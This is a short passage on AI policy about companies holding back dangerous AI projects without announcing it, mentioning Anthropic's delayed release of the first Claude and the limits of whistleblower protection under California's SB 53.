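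Companies can also show restraint without outsiders knowing. A company may decide not to start a dangerous project, or may drop a line of research because of a risk, and say nothing for fear of giving its rivals the idea. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude became widely known only after ChatGPT had made such models famous. A count of announced pauses therefore misses some decisions to hold back, as well as some cuts to safety work. Employees are the most likely to reveal either. California's SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger, but an employee who knows only that a test took one week instead of four might not be sure that the law covers her.
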